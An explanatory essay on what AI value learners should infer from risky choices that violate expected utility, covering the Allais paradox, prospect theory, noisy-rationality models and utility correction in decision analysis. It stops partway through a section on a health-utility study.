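# What AI systems should infer about people's values from risky choices that violate expected utility

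## How people choose under risk, and why expected utility cannot describe it

A value learner is an AI system that infers what a person values from their choices, demonstrations or stated preferences, and then acts on what it infers. For example, a robot that moves among pedestrians might learn how much people mind a near miss from their comparisons of its possible routes. To infer values from choices, the system needs a model of how people choose. Most methods use a model from economics, which assumes that people pick the option with the highest expected utility, apart from some random error. Since the 1950s, economists and psychologists have found that people facing risk depart from this model in systematic ways. These departures may be mistakes or may reflect something people care about, so deciding what a value learner should infer from them is partly a question about statistics and partly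 one about rationality.

### Expected utility and its axioms

Decision theorists use the word "lottery" for any option that yields each of several outcomes with a known probability. A ticket with a 25% chance of $30 is a lottery, and so is a medical treatment with a known success rate. A sure thing counts as a lottery with one outcome. Suppose that a lottery L yields the outcomes x₁, …, xₙ with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, and let u(x) be the utility of x, a number for how much the person wants it. The expected utility of L is then

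EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

Utility need not rise in proportion to money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* retells Daniel Bernoulli's 1738 example, in which paying 9,000 ducats for an even chance of 20,000 may be sensible for a rich man but not for a pauper. The gamble pays 10,000 ducats on average to either of them. But each additional ducat adds less utility than the one before, so the pauper who keeps his 9,000 can be maximising expected utility.

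For this reason, a single cautious choice is weak evidence against expected utility theory. In *Risk-aware Markov Decision Processes Using Cumulative Prospect Theory*, Brihaye, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) describe a coupon that buys either a 95% chance of €20 or, for €5 more, a riskier bet. Counting the extra €5, the riskier bet leaves the player €50 up with probability 0.51, level with probability 0.05 and €5 down with probability 0.44. Its average is €23.30, against €19 for the safe bet. They write that most people still take the safe bet and that expected utility theory cannot explain this. But the choice refutes the theory only if utility is proportional to money. Anyone who values a gain of €50 at less than about 1.86 times a gain of €20 can take the safe bet and still maximise expected utility. Refuting the theory requires at least two choices that no single utility function can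 fit.

We can tell which pairs of choices expected utility cannot describe from a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* states it with four axioms about a person's preferences between lotteries. Completeness holds if, for any two lotteries, the person either prefers one or finds them equally good. Transitivity holds if someone who finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, also finds C at least as good as A. Continuity holds if, whenever a lottery B ranks between a worse A and a better C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. Many people balk at continuity when A is death and C is a gain of $10, but the encyclopedia notes that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, which carries a small risk of death.

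The fourth axiom, independence, matters most here. Write pA + (1−p)C for a lottery that leads to A with probability p and otherwise to C, and read ≿ as "is at least as good as, for this person". Independence is the condition that

A ≿ B if and only if pA + (1−p)C ≿ pB + (1−p)C,

for every lottery C and every p above 0 and up to 1. The thought behind it is that C enters both mixtures with the same probability, so a person's opinion of C should have no bearing on the comparison.

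Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when there is a utility function for which the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. This function is unique apart from the choice of a zero and a unit, which makes the theorem useful for measurement. Suppose someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, prefers Bangkok to Amsterdam, and finds Bangkok exactly as good as a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff has a utility of 1, Bangkok has a utility of 3/4. A learner that infers the strength of preferences from risky choices makes the same inference, which is sound only if the person weights outcomes by their probabilities.

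### The Allais choices

In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described two choices in which he thought many sensible people would violate the independence axiom. The violation is easiest to see if each lottery is a draw of one ticket from a hundred.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice: A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| First choice: B | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
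| Second choice: C | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| Second choice: D | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Many people choose A over B because a 1% risk of getting nothing seems too high when they could have a million for certain. The same people choose D over C because they will probably win nothing either way, and a 10% chance seems hardly different from an 11% chance when the prize is five times as large.

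No utility function yields both preferences. Write u(5), u(1) and u(0) for the utilities of $5 million, $1 million and nothing:

A over B: u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.89u(1) + 0.01u(0), so 0.11u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0).

D over C: 0.10u(5) + 0.90u(0) > 0.11u(1) + 0.89u(0), so 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(1).

The two results contradict each other whatever the shape of u, so diminishing utility, which explained the pauper's choice and the choice of the safe coupon, cannot explain this pattern. The table shows where independence fails. Within each choice, the last column is the same for both options, and without that column A is identical to C and B to D. Someone who switches has let the shared column affect the comparison.

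The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017) cites an early test by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky in which 17 of 29 subjects showed Allais's pattern of choices. In *Advances in Prospect Theory* (1992), Tversky and Kahneman used a real event instead of stated chances, asking 156 money managers to choose between bets on the next day's change in the Dow Jones index. One option paid $25,000 whatever happened. The other paid $25,000 if the index rose by less than 30 points, nothing if it rose by 30 to 35, and $75,000 if it rose by more; 68% took the sure $25,000. In a second problem, both options paid nothing instead of $25,000 if the index rose by less than 30 points, and the other payoffs stayed the same. This time 77% chose the bet on $75,000. The same people answered both problems, and 53% of them violated expected utility by choosing the sure $25,000 in the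 first and the bet on $75,000 in the second.

### The certainty effect

The kind of reversal Allais found with millions also occurs with small sums, as Tversky and Kahneman (1981) showed in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. They told respondents that one participant in ten, picked at random beforehand, would play for real money. Of 77 people who chose between $30 for sure and an 80% chance of $45, 78% took the $30. Of 81 other people who chose between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $45, 58% chose the chance of $45.

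Both probabilities in the second problem are a quarter of those in the first. With u(0) = 0, a person who maximises expected utility takes the sure $30 if u(30) > 0.8u(45), and takes the 25% chance of $30 if 0.25u(30) > 0.20u(45). Dividing the second inequality by 0.25 gives the first. Each lottery in the second problem is equivalent to a 25% chance of playing the corresponding lottery in the first and a 75% chance of getting nothing, so the independence axiom requires the same preference in both problems. Because separate groups answered the two problems, we cannot observe any one person switching. But if the groups were alike, at least 36% of such people (78 minus 42) would prefer the $30 in the first problem and the $45 in the second.

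In *Prospect theory*, Kahneman and Tversky (1979) had named this tendency the certainty effect, because people give extra weight to outcomes that are certain rather than merely likely. Cutting the probability of a gain from 1 to 0.25 therefore reduces an option's appeal more than cutting it from 0.8 to 0.2, although both cuts are by a factor of four. With losses, the same effect makes the certain option less attractive. In a question about an epidemic, most of the 1981 respondents preferred an 80% chance of losing 100 lives to a sure loss of 75. When both probabilities were divided by ten, most preferred a 10% chance of losing 75 to an 8% chance of losing 100.

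A third group, of 85 people, chose between the same prizes in a two-stage game. The game had a 75% chance of ending at the first stage. Players who reached the second stage would receive either $30 for sure or an 80% chance of $45, and they had to choose between these before the game began. Over the whole game, the options are again a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $45, yet 74% chose the $30, almost as many as when it really was certain. Any theory that assigns one value to each lottery, including expected utility, must give the same answer for the two-stage game and its single-stage equivalent, however it treats the probabilities. Explaining why people chose differently in the two versions also requires an account of how they picture the problem before they evaluate it.

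### Rank-dependent utility

The obvious repair is to keep utility but replace each probability with a weight inferred from the person's choices. A probability weighting function w gives these weights, with w(0) = 0 and w(1) = 1. Kahneman and Tversky's first version of prospect theory, published in 1979, applied w to each outcome's probability separately, which can value a lottery with many outcomes above its best prize. Suppose that w(0.1) is about 0.19, as in their later estimates. For a lottery with ten equally likely prizes, all between $9 and $10, the weights add up to about 1.9. If utility is linear in money, the lottery is then valued at more than $16, so the theory predicts that people will choose it over a sure $10. That choice would violate stochastic dominance, because no prize in the lottery is worth more than $10. The 1979 theory avoided the most obvious cases by assuming that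 people discard dominated options before weighting the outcomes.

In 1982 the economist John Quiggin found a neater way out. He applied w to the chance of doing at least so well, instead of to the chance of each single outcome. Rank the outcomes from the best, x₁, to the worst, xₙ. Rank-dependent utility is

RDU(L) = π₁u(x₁) + π₂u(x₂) + … + πₙu(xₙ), where πᵢ = w(p₁ + … + pᵢ) − w(p₁ + … + pᵢ₋₁),

and the best outcome simply gets π₁ = w(p₁). In words, the weight of an outcome is the weight of getting that outcome or better, minus the weight of getting something strictly better. The weights always add up to 1, so the ten prizes between $9 and $10 can no longer be worth $16. If w(p) = p, each weight equals the probability and the formula reduces to expected utility.

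For w, Tversky and Kahneman in 1992 used a function with a single parameter,

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1−p)^γ)^(1/γ),

and for gains they estimated γ = 0.61. With that value the function raises probabilities below about 0.34 and lowers those above it. It is steep near 0 and near 1 and flat in between, so a change of one percentage point matters most when it turns an impossibility into a possibility or a likelihood into a certainty.

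Because of this shape, the weight a prize gets depends on its rank. If three prizes each have a probability of one third, the best gets a weight of about 0.34, the middle one 0.18 and the worst 0.49. A person with these weights overweights the worst prize and underweights the middle one, even if their utility is exactly proportional to money. Their caution can therefore come from the weights as well as from the curve of u, which is the only possible source under expected utility.

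The certainty effect now follows. Take utility to be linear in money, and use w(0.8) ≈ 0.61, w(0.25) ≈ 0.29 and w(0.2) ≈ 0.26.

| Option | Weight of the prize | Value |
|---|---|---|
| $30 for sure | 1 | 30 |
| 80% chance of $45 | 0.61 | 27.3 |
| 25% chance of $30 | 0.29 | 8.7 |
| 20% chance of $45 | 0.26 | 11.7 |

The sure $30 beats the 80% chance of $45, and the 20% chance of $45 beats the 25% chance of $30, matching the majority choices in 1981. More generally, a person makes both choices whenever the ratio u(30)/u(45) lies between w(0.8)/w(1), about 0.61, and w(0.2)/w(0.25), about 0.90. Under expected utility, both limits equal 0.8, so no ratio can lie between them.

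The weighting function can account for Allais's choices only if utility also flattens a good deal between $1 million and $5 million. The single ticket that yields nothing in lottery B has a probability of 0.01, but its weight is 1 − w(0.99), about 0.09. In the second choice, the step from a 10% to an 11% chance of winning has a weight of only w(0.11) − w(0.10), about 0.009. One ticket in a hundred therefore counts roughly ten times as much when it makes the difference between a certain gain and a likely one. With u(0) = 0, the formula yields Allais's pattern for anyone who values $5 million between 1.05 and 1.47 times as much as $1 million. Under expected utility both limits are 1.10, so no ratio yields the pattern. Someone with linear utility would have a ratio of 5 and would gamble on the $5 million both times. The exact limits are not very reliable, because Tversky and Kahneman claimed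 a good fit for their formula only between probabilities of 0.05 and 0.95.

### Gains, losses and the reference point

Rank-dependent utility, like expected utility, assumes that people care only about what they end up with. The 1992 experiment showed that they also care whether they have gained or lost from where they started. Subjects compared two lotteries, each an even chance of two sums. The first was a loss of $20 or a gain of $50. The second was a loss of $50 or a gain of x, and subjects chose the x that made the two lotteries equally attractive. The median answer was $112, so people wanted $62 more of possible gain to accept $30 more of possible loss. The experimenters then added $70 to every fixed amount, so that no one could lose anything. The lower sum was now $50 in the first lottery and $20 in the second, still a difference of $30, but people wanted only $29 more in the higher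 sum to make up for it.

Cumulative prospect theory, the model that Tversky and Kahneman built to accommodate such results, begins with a reference point, often the person's present position, and treats outcomes as gains or losses from it. A value function takes the place of utility:

v(x) = x^0.88 for gains, and v(x) = −λ(−x)^0.88 for losses, with λ = 2.25.

The exponent below 1 makes each further dollar of gain or loss matter a little less than the last. The factor λ measures loss aversion, which is how much more a loss matters than a gain of the same size. The rank-dependent formula then applies separately to gains, ranked from the best downwards, and to losses, ranked from the worst upwards. Losses have their own weighting function, with the parameter δ = 0.69 in place of γ. The value of the whole lottery is the sum of the values for gains and losses.

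One of the paper's examples shows how the parts of the theory combine. You roll a die. If the number is even, you receive that many dollars; if it is odd, you pay that many. You gain 50 cents on average. With the 1992 parameters, the gains contribute about 1.64 to the game's value, and the losses contribute about −1.37 before loss aversion and −3.08 after it. The total is −1.44, which is as bad as a sure loss of 60 cents. That sure loss is the game's certainty equivalent, the sure amount that the person finds exactly as good as the game. Someone who fits the theory would therefore pay up to 60 cents to avoid playing, even though they would gain money on average.

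The parameters come from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who were each paid $25 for three one-hour sessions. A computer displayed a lottery and a series of sure amounts, and the student chose between the lottery and each amount. The experimenters estimated the lottery's certainty equivalent from the point where the student's choices switched. The median student valued a 5% chance of winning $100 at $14 and a 95% chance at $78. The median student treated a 5% chance of losing $100 as equivalent to a sure loss of $8, and a 95% chance as equivalent to a sure loss of $84. The students thus tended to take risks for unlikely gains and likely losses and to avoid them for likely gains and unlikely losses, and 22 of the 25 showed this fourfold pattern. The numbers 0.61, 0.69, 0.88 and 2.25 are medians of the estimates for each student. A good deal of computer science has since used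 them as default settings, though they may not fit other people, or any one person, well.

### What a value learner assumes

A value learner cannot expect anyone to choose with perfect consistency, and the usual way to allow for lapses is the noisily rational model. Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, use it to learn what people want from a robot's behaviour. The probability that a person prefers A to B is

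P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(V(A) − V(B)))),

where V is the value of an option to the person and β is a positive number for how reliably the person picks the better one. With β near zero the choice is a coin toss. With a large β the better option wins almost every time. Researchers also call this the Boltzmann-rational model, and for pairwise choices it has the form of the Bradley-Terry model in statistics. Most preference learning, Tung and colleagues observe, sets V equal to expected utility.

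The noise term cannot account for the certainty effect. If we model the 1981 respondents as a single noisy chooser who values lotteries by expected utility, the 78% who took the sure $30 imply that β(V(A) − V(B)) is about 1.27. Cutting both probabilities to a quarter also cuts the difference in expected utility to a quarter, which lowers this value to about 0.32, and the model predicts that 58% will choose the $30. In fact 42% did. Noise of this kind can shrink a majority towards an even split but cannot reverse it. This is misspecification, a mismatch between the model of choice that a learner assumes and the way people really choose, and more data of the same sort will not remove it.

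A designer who accepts this has four options. The learner can correct departures from expected utility, treating them as mistakes and acting on the utilities it estimates the person would have followed without them. It can respect them, because a dislike of uncertainty or of the worst outcome may be part of what the person wants. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Allais himself took the choices of otherwise rational people as evidence that reason permits violations of independence. The learner can model the departures explicitly, as Tung and colleagues do, by estimating probability weights and loss aversion together with the person's values. Or it can ask the person to reconsider. After giving Allais answers in Paris in 1952 that violated the axioms, the statistician Leonard Savage reconsidered and changed his preferences to fit them.

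## What a learner gets wrong when it assumes expected utility

Most value learners assume expected utility and treat choices that violate it as noise, rather than taking any of these four options. We can work out exactly what such a learner gets wrong by stipulating the values of an imaginary person.

### Weights mistaken for utilities

A hypothetical woman values money linearly up to $100 and weights probabilities with Tversky and Kahneman's function, with γ = 0.61. She gives a 10% probability a weight of 0.186, so she finds a 10% chance of $100 exactly as good as $18.60 for sure. Her certainty equivalents for a 50% and a 90% chance of $100 are $42.10 and $71.20.

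Real people give similar answers. For 10%, 50% and 90% chances of $50, the students' median certainty equivalents in the 1992 experiment were $9, $21 and $37, and hers would be $9.30, $21.00 and $35.60. The students valued an even chance of $100 at $36, which is less than she would, partly because their value function for money was slightly curved.

Suppose a learner observes her three answers and assumes that she maximises expected utility. It can set u(0) = 0 and u(100) = 1, so that a 10% chance of $100 has an expected utility of 0.1. Since she finds this chance as good as $18.60, the learner infers that u(18.6) = 0.1. In the same way, it infers that u(42.1) = 0.5 and u(71.2) = 0.9.

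These points lie on an S-shaped curve, shallow at both ends and steep in the middle. According to the curve, a dollar between $18.6 and $42.1 matters to her about three times as much as one of the first $18.6, and about five times as much as one of the last $29, when in fact all these dollars matter to her equally. Yet the curve fits her answers perfectly, and would still fit if the learner asked about every other chance of winning $100. The learner has mistaken her probability weights for part of her utility, a risk that Tung and colleagues also point out for robots that learn from people's comparisons.

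The mistake becomes apparent when the learner values a different kind of lottery. The table compares this learner with two others that have her weights, one that copies them and one that removes them.

| Lottery | Assumes expected utility | Copies her weights | Removes her weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even chance of $18.6 or $71.2 | $42.1 | $40.7 | $44.9 |
| 10% chance of $42.1, otherwise nothing | $13.2 | $7.8 | $4.2 |

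For the first lottery, the mistaken learner computes an expected utility of 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.5, which is the utility it has assigned to $42.1. The woman gives the better prize a weight of 0.421, so she values the lottery at 18.6 + 0.421 × (71.2 − 18.6), or $40.7. Without the weights, the lottery's value is the average of the two prizes, $44.9.

These differences are small, but they change what a system would do for her. If the sure offer is $41.50, a learner that copies her weights takes the money, as she would, while the learner that assumes expected utility and the one that removes her weights both take the lottery. If the offer is $43.50, only the learner that removes her weights still takes the lottery. The learner that assumes expected utility is therefore wrong to take the lottery over $41.50 if her weights are part of what she wants, and wrong to take the $43.50 if they are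 errors.

The mistaken learner does not always end up between the other two. It values the second lottery at $13.2, so it would pay $10 on her behalf for a ticket that she values at $7.8 and that returns $4.2 on average. The learner makes this mistake because it relies on the independence axiom. She finds $42.1 as good as an even chance of $100, so the learner substitutes that even chance for the lottery's $42.1 prize. The 10% chance of winning the prize then becomes a 5% chance of $100, for which she would pay $13.2. But she violates independence and does not accept the substitution.

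The error can also affect decisions that involve no risk. Suppose a system divides $37 between two people exactly like her by maximizing the sum of their utilities. Any division is equally good, since each person values every dollar the same. But the mistaken learner has inferred a utility of 0.4 for $37 and only about 0.1 for half of it, so it gives all the money to one person, which it calculates to be about twice as good as an equal split.

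Further questions could reveal the mistake if they were the right ones. The first lottery in the table would be a poor test, because the learner's prediction is only $1.40 from her true answer. When Tversky and Kahneman gave their students the same lotteries in different sessions, the two sets of certainty equivalents had an average correlation of only 0.55, and that kind of variation could easily hide a gap of $1.40. The 10% ticket would be a better test, because the prediction there is more than $5 too high.

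### Allais's choices as noise

No utility function fits Allais's pattern of choices, so a noisily rational learner has to treat some of them as random error. In his two problems, with the lotteries labelled as before,

EU(A) − EU(B) = 0.11u(1) − 0.10u(5) − 0.01u(0) = EU(C) − EU(D).

Because the two differences are equal, the learner must predict the same share of safe choices in both problems, no matter what utilities and β it estimates.

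Suppose 80% of people choose the safe A in the first problem and 20% choose the safer C in the second. If equally many people answer each, the likelihood of the data rises and falls with q(1 − q), where q is the share the learner predicts will choose the safer option. This is highest at q = 0.5, so the best fit is 50% in both problems. The learner can get this by setting β to zero, which makes every choice a coin toss. It can also set u(5) to 1.10 times u(1), which implies that people care very little about the extra $4 million and find the options equally good. Either way, it misses the strong majority in each problem.

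The learner's conclusion can even depend on the mix of questions. If the learner has three times as many answers to the first problem as to the second, the best fit is a 65% chance of choosing the safe option, and it infers that people prefer the safe option in both problems. If the proportions are reversed, the best fit is 35%, and it infers that people prefer the gamble in both.

Tversky and Kahneman found a milder version of this pattern among 98 Stanford students, who chose between bets on a football game against Berkeley. One option paid $10 whatever happened. The other paid $10 if Stanford failed to win, $30 if it won by up to ten points and nothing if it won by more. The sure $10 was chosen by 64%. When both options instead paid nothing if Stanford failed to win, only 34% chose the safer one. The difference in expected utility between the options is the same in both problems, whatever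 chances the students gave their team. A learner that assumes people are noisily rational must therefore predict the same share for both, and its best prediction is that 49% will choose the safer option.

According to Ryan's *Stochastic Expected Utility for Binary Choice* (2018), Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden tested the prediction of equal shares in 1998, and their data firmly reject it. Ryan points out that such a result counts against assuming both that people value lotteries by expected utility and that the noise depends only on differences in that value. Some economists would rather give up the second assumption. One alternative puts the randomness into the utility function, so that a person draws a new u for each choice and maximises expected utility without error. But for every u, A beats B exactly when C beats D, so this model also predicts equal shares and fails in the same way.

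Noise can explain more in experiments like the one with $30 and $45, where scaling down both probabilities shrinks a noisy chooser's majority but cannot reverse it. *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (Echenique and Tserenjigmid, 2026) therefore recommends a stricter test, which counts a violation only if the majority switches to the other option. A survey of 143 such experiments had found evidence for the certainty effect in 78%, but under the stricter test, 41% show the effect and 7% show its reverse. In many of the other experiments, a learner that attributed the change to noise might have been right.

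People also depart from expected utility in opposite directions, depending on the probabilities. In *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) gave 2,102 people online problems with 20 different combinations of probabilities. Allais's pattern appeared near his original probabilities, but across much of the range people were more willing to gamble when the alternative was certain. Expected utility rules out both patterns, so a designer cannot correct the learner's estimates by always adjusting them in the same direction.

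Many designers instead adjust β, the parameter for how reliably people choose the better option. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) tested this on simulated people with systematic biases.

Estimating how noisy a person's choices were (the parameter β) helped, but no value of β could always capture a systematic bias. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) even found cases in which treating a biased person as merely noisy was worse than making no inference at all.

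A more selective method lowers β only for suspicious answers. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) applies it to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a language model on people's comparisons of its responses. A second language model estimates how likely each comparison is to reflect a cognitive bias, and the learner gives less weight to comparisons that are more likely to be biased. The method made the trained models less biased on questions with a known right answer, such as whether a woman is more likely to be a bank teller or a feminist bank teller. Allais's problems have no known right answer. Choosing A is reasonable and so is choosing D, but making both choices violates independence. A model that assesses one comparison at a time therefore has no basis for flagging either choice.

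Treating a bias as noise can reverse the preference a learner infers. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give an example about temptation rather than risk. A simulated person eats at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. A learner that allows for temptation gives a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the café, while one that ignores temptation infers a preference for doughnuts and treats one of the person's routes as noise.

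### From small stakes to large ones

The learner's errors can be far larger than those described so far when it uses choices about small sums to predict choices about large ones, rather than about sums like those it has observed. Many people would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110. The median student in the 1992 experiment wanted a possible gain of $202 before accepting an even chance of losing $100. If utility depends on total wealth, expected utility theory can explain turning down the $110 bet only by the curvature of u. Gaining $110 must add no more utility than losing $100 would take away.

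In 2000 the economist Matthew Rabin proved that this explanation has absurd consequences. If a person with diminishing utility turns down the bet at every level of wealth, they must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum, including a billion dollars.

A short version of the argument divides wealth into $110 steps, counting up and down from what the person has now. Turning down the bet means each step adds no more utility than the $100 just below it. Because marginal utility diminishes, the top $100 of any step adds at most 10/11 of that step's utility. Each step therefore adds at most 10/11 as much utility as the step below it.

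Let D be the utility of the step just below the person's present wealth. All the steps above, however many there are, add up to at most

D × (10/11 + (10/11)² + (10/11)³ + …) = 10D.

Going down, each step is worth at least 1.1 times the one before. Losing eight steps, or $880, therefore costs at least

D × (1 + 1.1 + 1.1² + … + 1.1⁷) ≈ 11.4D.

A loss of $880 thus outweighs any possible gain, and so does a loss of $1,000.

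Rabin also gave examples that do not require knowing how a person would choose at every level of wealth. Suppose a person turns down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $105 whenever their wealth is below $350,000, and assume only that their utility does not start to curve upwards above that level. Expected utility then implies that, with $340,000, they would turn down an even chance of losing $4,000 or gaining $635,670.

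Under expected utility, the students' answers would have even stranger implications. If someone turns down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $200 at every level of wealth, each additional $200 is worth at most half as much to them as the previous $200. All further gains together are then worth no more than the last $200 they already have, so they must refuse an even chance of losing $200, however large the prize.

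Other answers from the same students suggest that their caution did not come from diminishing marginal utility. To accept an even chance of losing $25, the median student wanted a possible gain of $61, or 2.44 times the loss. For losses of $50, $100 and $150, the median answers were $101, $202 and $280, the last only 1.87 times the loss. Diminishing marginal utility implies that this ratio never falls as the stakes rise, because each further dollar lost hurts at least as much as the one before and each further dollar gained helps no more than the one before.

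If the woman in the first example applies the same weights to final wealth, she gives the better outcome of an even bet a weight of 0.42 and the worse one 0.58. She turns down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, but accepts once the possible gain reaches $138. Her caution grows only in proportion to the stakes, so when the possible loss is $1,000, she accepts at a possible gain of $1,377. A learner that explained her first refusal by the curvature of her utility function at every level of wealth would turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining $1 million, which she would gladly take.

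Expected utility theory does not require utility to depend on total wealth, and some economists have defended it on this ground. Schechter (2006), in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*, cites a reply to Rabin by James Cox and Vjollca Sadiraj, who argue that his result is a problem for the expected utility of wealth but not for the expected utility of income. If u applies to the amounts won and lost, refusing a $100 bet shows only the shape of u near zero, and a learner cannot assume that shape holds at every level of wealth. The learner then needs separate evidence about large stakes, and it can still mistake weights for utilities, as the learner with the S-shaped curve did even though it assigned utilities to winnings rather than wealth.

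Safra and Segal (2008) show in *Calibration Results for Non-Expected Utility Theories* that arguments like Rabin's also apply to general theories of choice that drop expected utility. A designer who adds probability weights to a learner therefore still has to check what the fitted model implies for stakes much larger than those in the data.

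## The case for correcting risky choices to fit expected utility

When Savage's own answers to Allais's problems violated the axioms, he kept the axioms and changed one of his answers. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), he explained that he had at first preferred the sure prize in the first problem and the long shot in the second, and that both answers still attracted him. He then wrote the options out as tickets in a draw of a hundred, like lotteries A to D above, and saw that only tickets 1 to 11 mattered. For those tickets, both problems offer the same choice between a sure $500,000, the smaller prize in his version, and ten chances in eleven of $2.5 million. He preferred the sure $500,000, so he kept his first answer and reversed his second, and wrote that in doing so he had "corrected an error".

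He compared himself to a man buying a car for $2,134.56 who is tempted to add a radio because the new total, $2,228.41, hardly looks different. If the man already owned the car, he would never pay $93.85 for a radio. The difference between a 10% and an 11% chance of winning can look trivial in the same way, and in both cases the person is making a mistake by their own standards.

Most people never go through this exercise, so a value learner usually has only their first answers. Those who favour correction hold that people have real utilities, that expected utility is the right guide to acting on them, and that probability weighting and loss aversion merely distort our measurement of them. They think the learner should estimate the distortion, remove it and maximise expected utility using the corrected utilities. In the earlier example, this learner would remove the woman's weights even when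 she would choose differently herself.

### Why the advice and the measurement need different theories

This view comes from decision analysis, in which analysts help clients such as hospitals and firms make hard choices. Experts supply the probabilities, the client supplies the utilities, and the analyst calculates which option has the highest expected utility. Wakker and Deneffe, in *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown* (1996), accept expected utility as the standard for the final calculation. But they point out that asking clients about their preferences is a descriptive task. The analyst has to interpret answers from people who do not maximise expected utility, and so needs a theory of how they actually choose.

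An adviser can consistently use one theory to interpret people's answers and another to advise them, but needs a reason to prefer expected utility as the guide to action. Savage's tickets provide one reason. Another is that people who violate independence may make plans they later abandon. Wakker and Deneffe add the practical point that none of the rival theories was ready for use in giving advice. *What Common Ground Exists for Descriptive, Prescriptive, and Normative Utility Theories?* (1994) offers some support from behaviour: most people try to follow the most basic principles of rationality in real situations, though they are likely to fail in complex ones. If so, correction helps people do what they were already trying to do, provided that independence is one of those principles, which Allais would have denied.

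### Two questions that should have the same answer

An analyst can measure someone's utility for a sum of money, on a scale from 0 for nothing to 1 for $100, with either of two questions. In the certainty-equivalence question, the analyst fixes a lottery, say an even chance of $100, and asks what sure sum the person would find equally good. In the probability-equivalence question, the analyst fixes a sure sum and varies the chance of winning $100 until the person finds the two equally good. Under expected utility, if x for sure is as good as a chance p of $100, then u(x) = p, whichever question the analyst asks.

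The two questions should therefore assign the same utility to the same sum. In practice, probability equivalence yields systematically higher utilities, as John Hershey and Paul Schoemaker found in 1985. Such discrepancies matter most in medicine, where researchers call the probability-equivalence question the standard gamble. They ask what chance of full health, with immediate death as the alternative, would be as good as living in some state of illness for certain. Health economists multiply the resulting utility by years of life to get quality-adjusted life-years, which they use to compare treatments. *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement Under Risk* (Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues, 2007) cites an earlier study in which the utility of one health state ranged from 0.48 to 0.80 depending on the procedure. A treatment that restores someone from that state to full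 health for ten years is worth 5.2 quality-adjusted life-years on the lowest estimate and 2.0 on the highest.

Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility*, proposed to remove the discrepancy with formulas from prospect theory. The formulas depend on what the person takes as a reference point. The usual conjecture is that people adopt an outcome that stays fixed while the analyst varies something else. In the probability-equivalence question the sure outcome stays fixed, so the person thinks of it as already theirs and sees the lottery as a chance to gain or lose. In the certainty-equivalence question the lottery stays fixed, and the evidence suggested that people measure from its worst outcome, so that nothing counts as a loss. Write w⁺ and w⁻ for the weighting functions for gains and losses. The corrected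 utilities are then

from certainty equivalence: u(x) = w⁺(p),

from probability equivalence: u(x) = w⁺(p) / (w⁺(p) + λw⁻(1−p)).

The second formula follows from setting the weighted gain equal to the weighted loss. The person gains 1 − u(x) by moving from x to the best outcome and loses u(x) by falling to the worst, so they are indifferent when w⁺(p)(1 − u(x)) = λw⁻(1−p)u(x).

To check the formulas, suppose the woman who values every dollar up to $100 equally also has Tversky and Kahneman's parameters for losses. An analyst who assumes expected utility infers from her certainty equivalents, as before, that u(42.1) = 0.5. The analyst then asks her what chance of $100 would be as good as $42.10 for sure. She sees the gamble as a possible gain of $57.90 and a possible loss of $42.10, relative to the sure amount. At a 70% chance of $100, the gain has a weighted value of 0.534 × 57.9, or about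 31, and the loss has a weighted value of 2.25 × 0.328 × 42.1, also about 31. She therefore answers 70%, and the analyst infers that u(42.1) = 0.7.

Her real utility for $42.10 is 0.42. The first formula gives w⁺(0.5) = 0.42, and the second gives 0.534 / (0.534 + 2.25 × 0.328) = 0.42. The formulas work for her because she obeys the theory behind them. They also require the right reference point, which prospect theory does not specify. If she had measured the lottery in the certainty-equivalence question from its best outcome instead of its worst, the correct formula would have been 1 − w⁻(1−p), which gives 0.55 for the same answer.

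### How well the correction works on real answers

The 2001 paper tested the proposal on real respondents. With Tversky and Kahneman's median parameters, the correction removed all the systematic discrepancies between the certainty-equivalence and probability-equivalence utilities. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker would prefer an analyst to work through the biases with the client in an interactive session rather than rely on the formulas, but when that is not possible, they recommend corrected utilities over uncorrected ones.

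The 2007 study was a harder test of the correction because it used five kinds of question instead of two. Sixty-five economics students in Murcia attended five one-hour sessions, at least a week apart, and answered one kind of question in each. They imagined living for 13, 24 or 38 years in each of two health states. The milder state, A, involved some problems with walking and washing, moderate pain and moderate anxiety.

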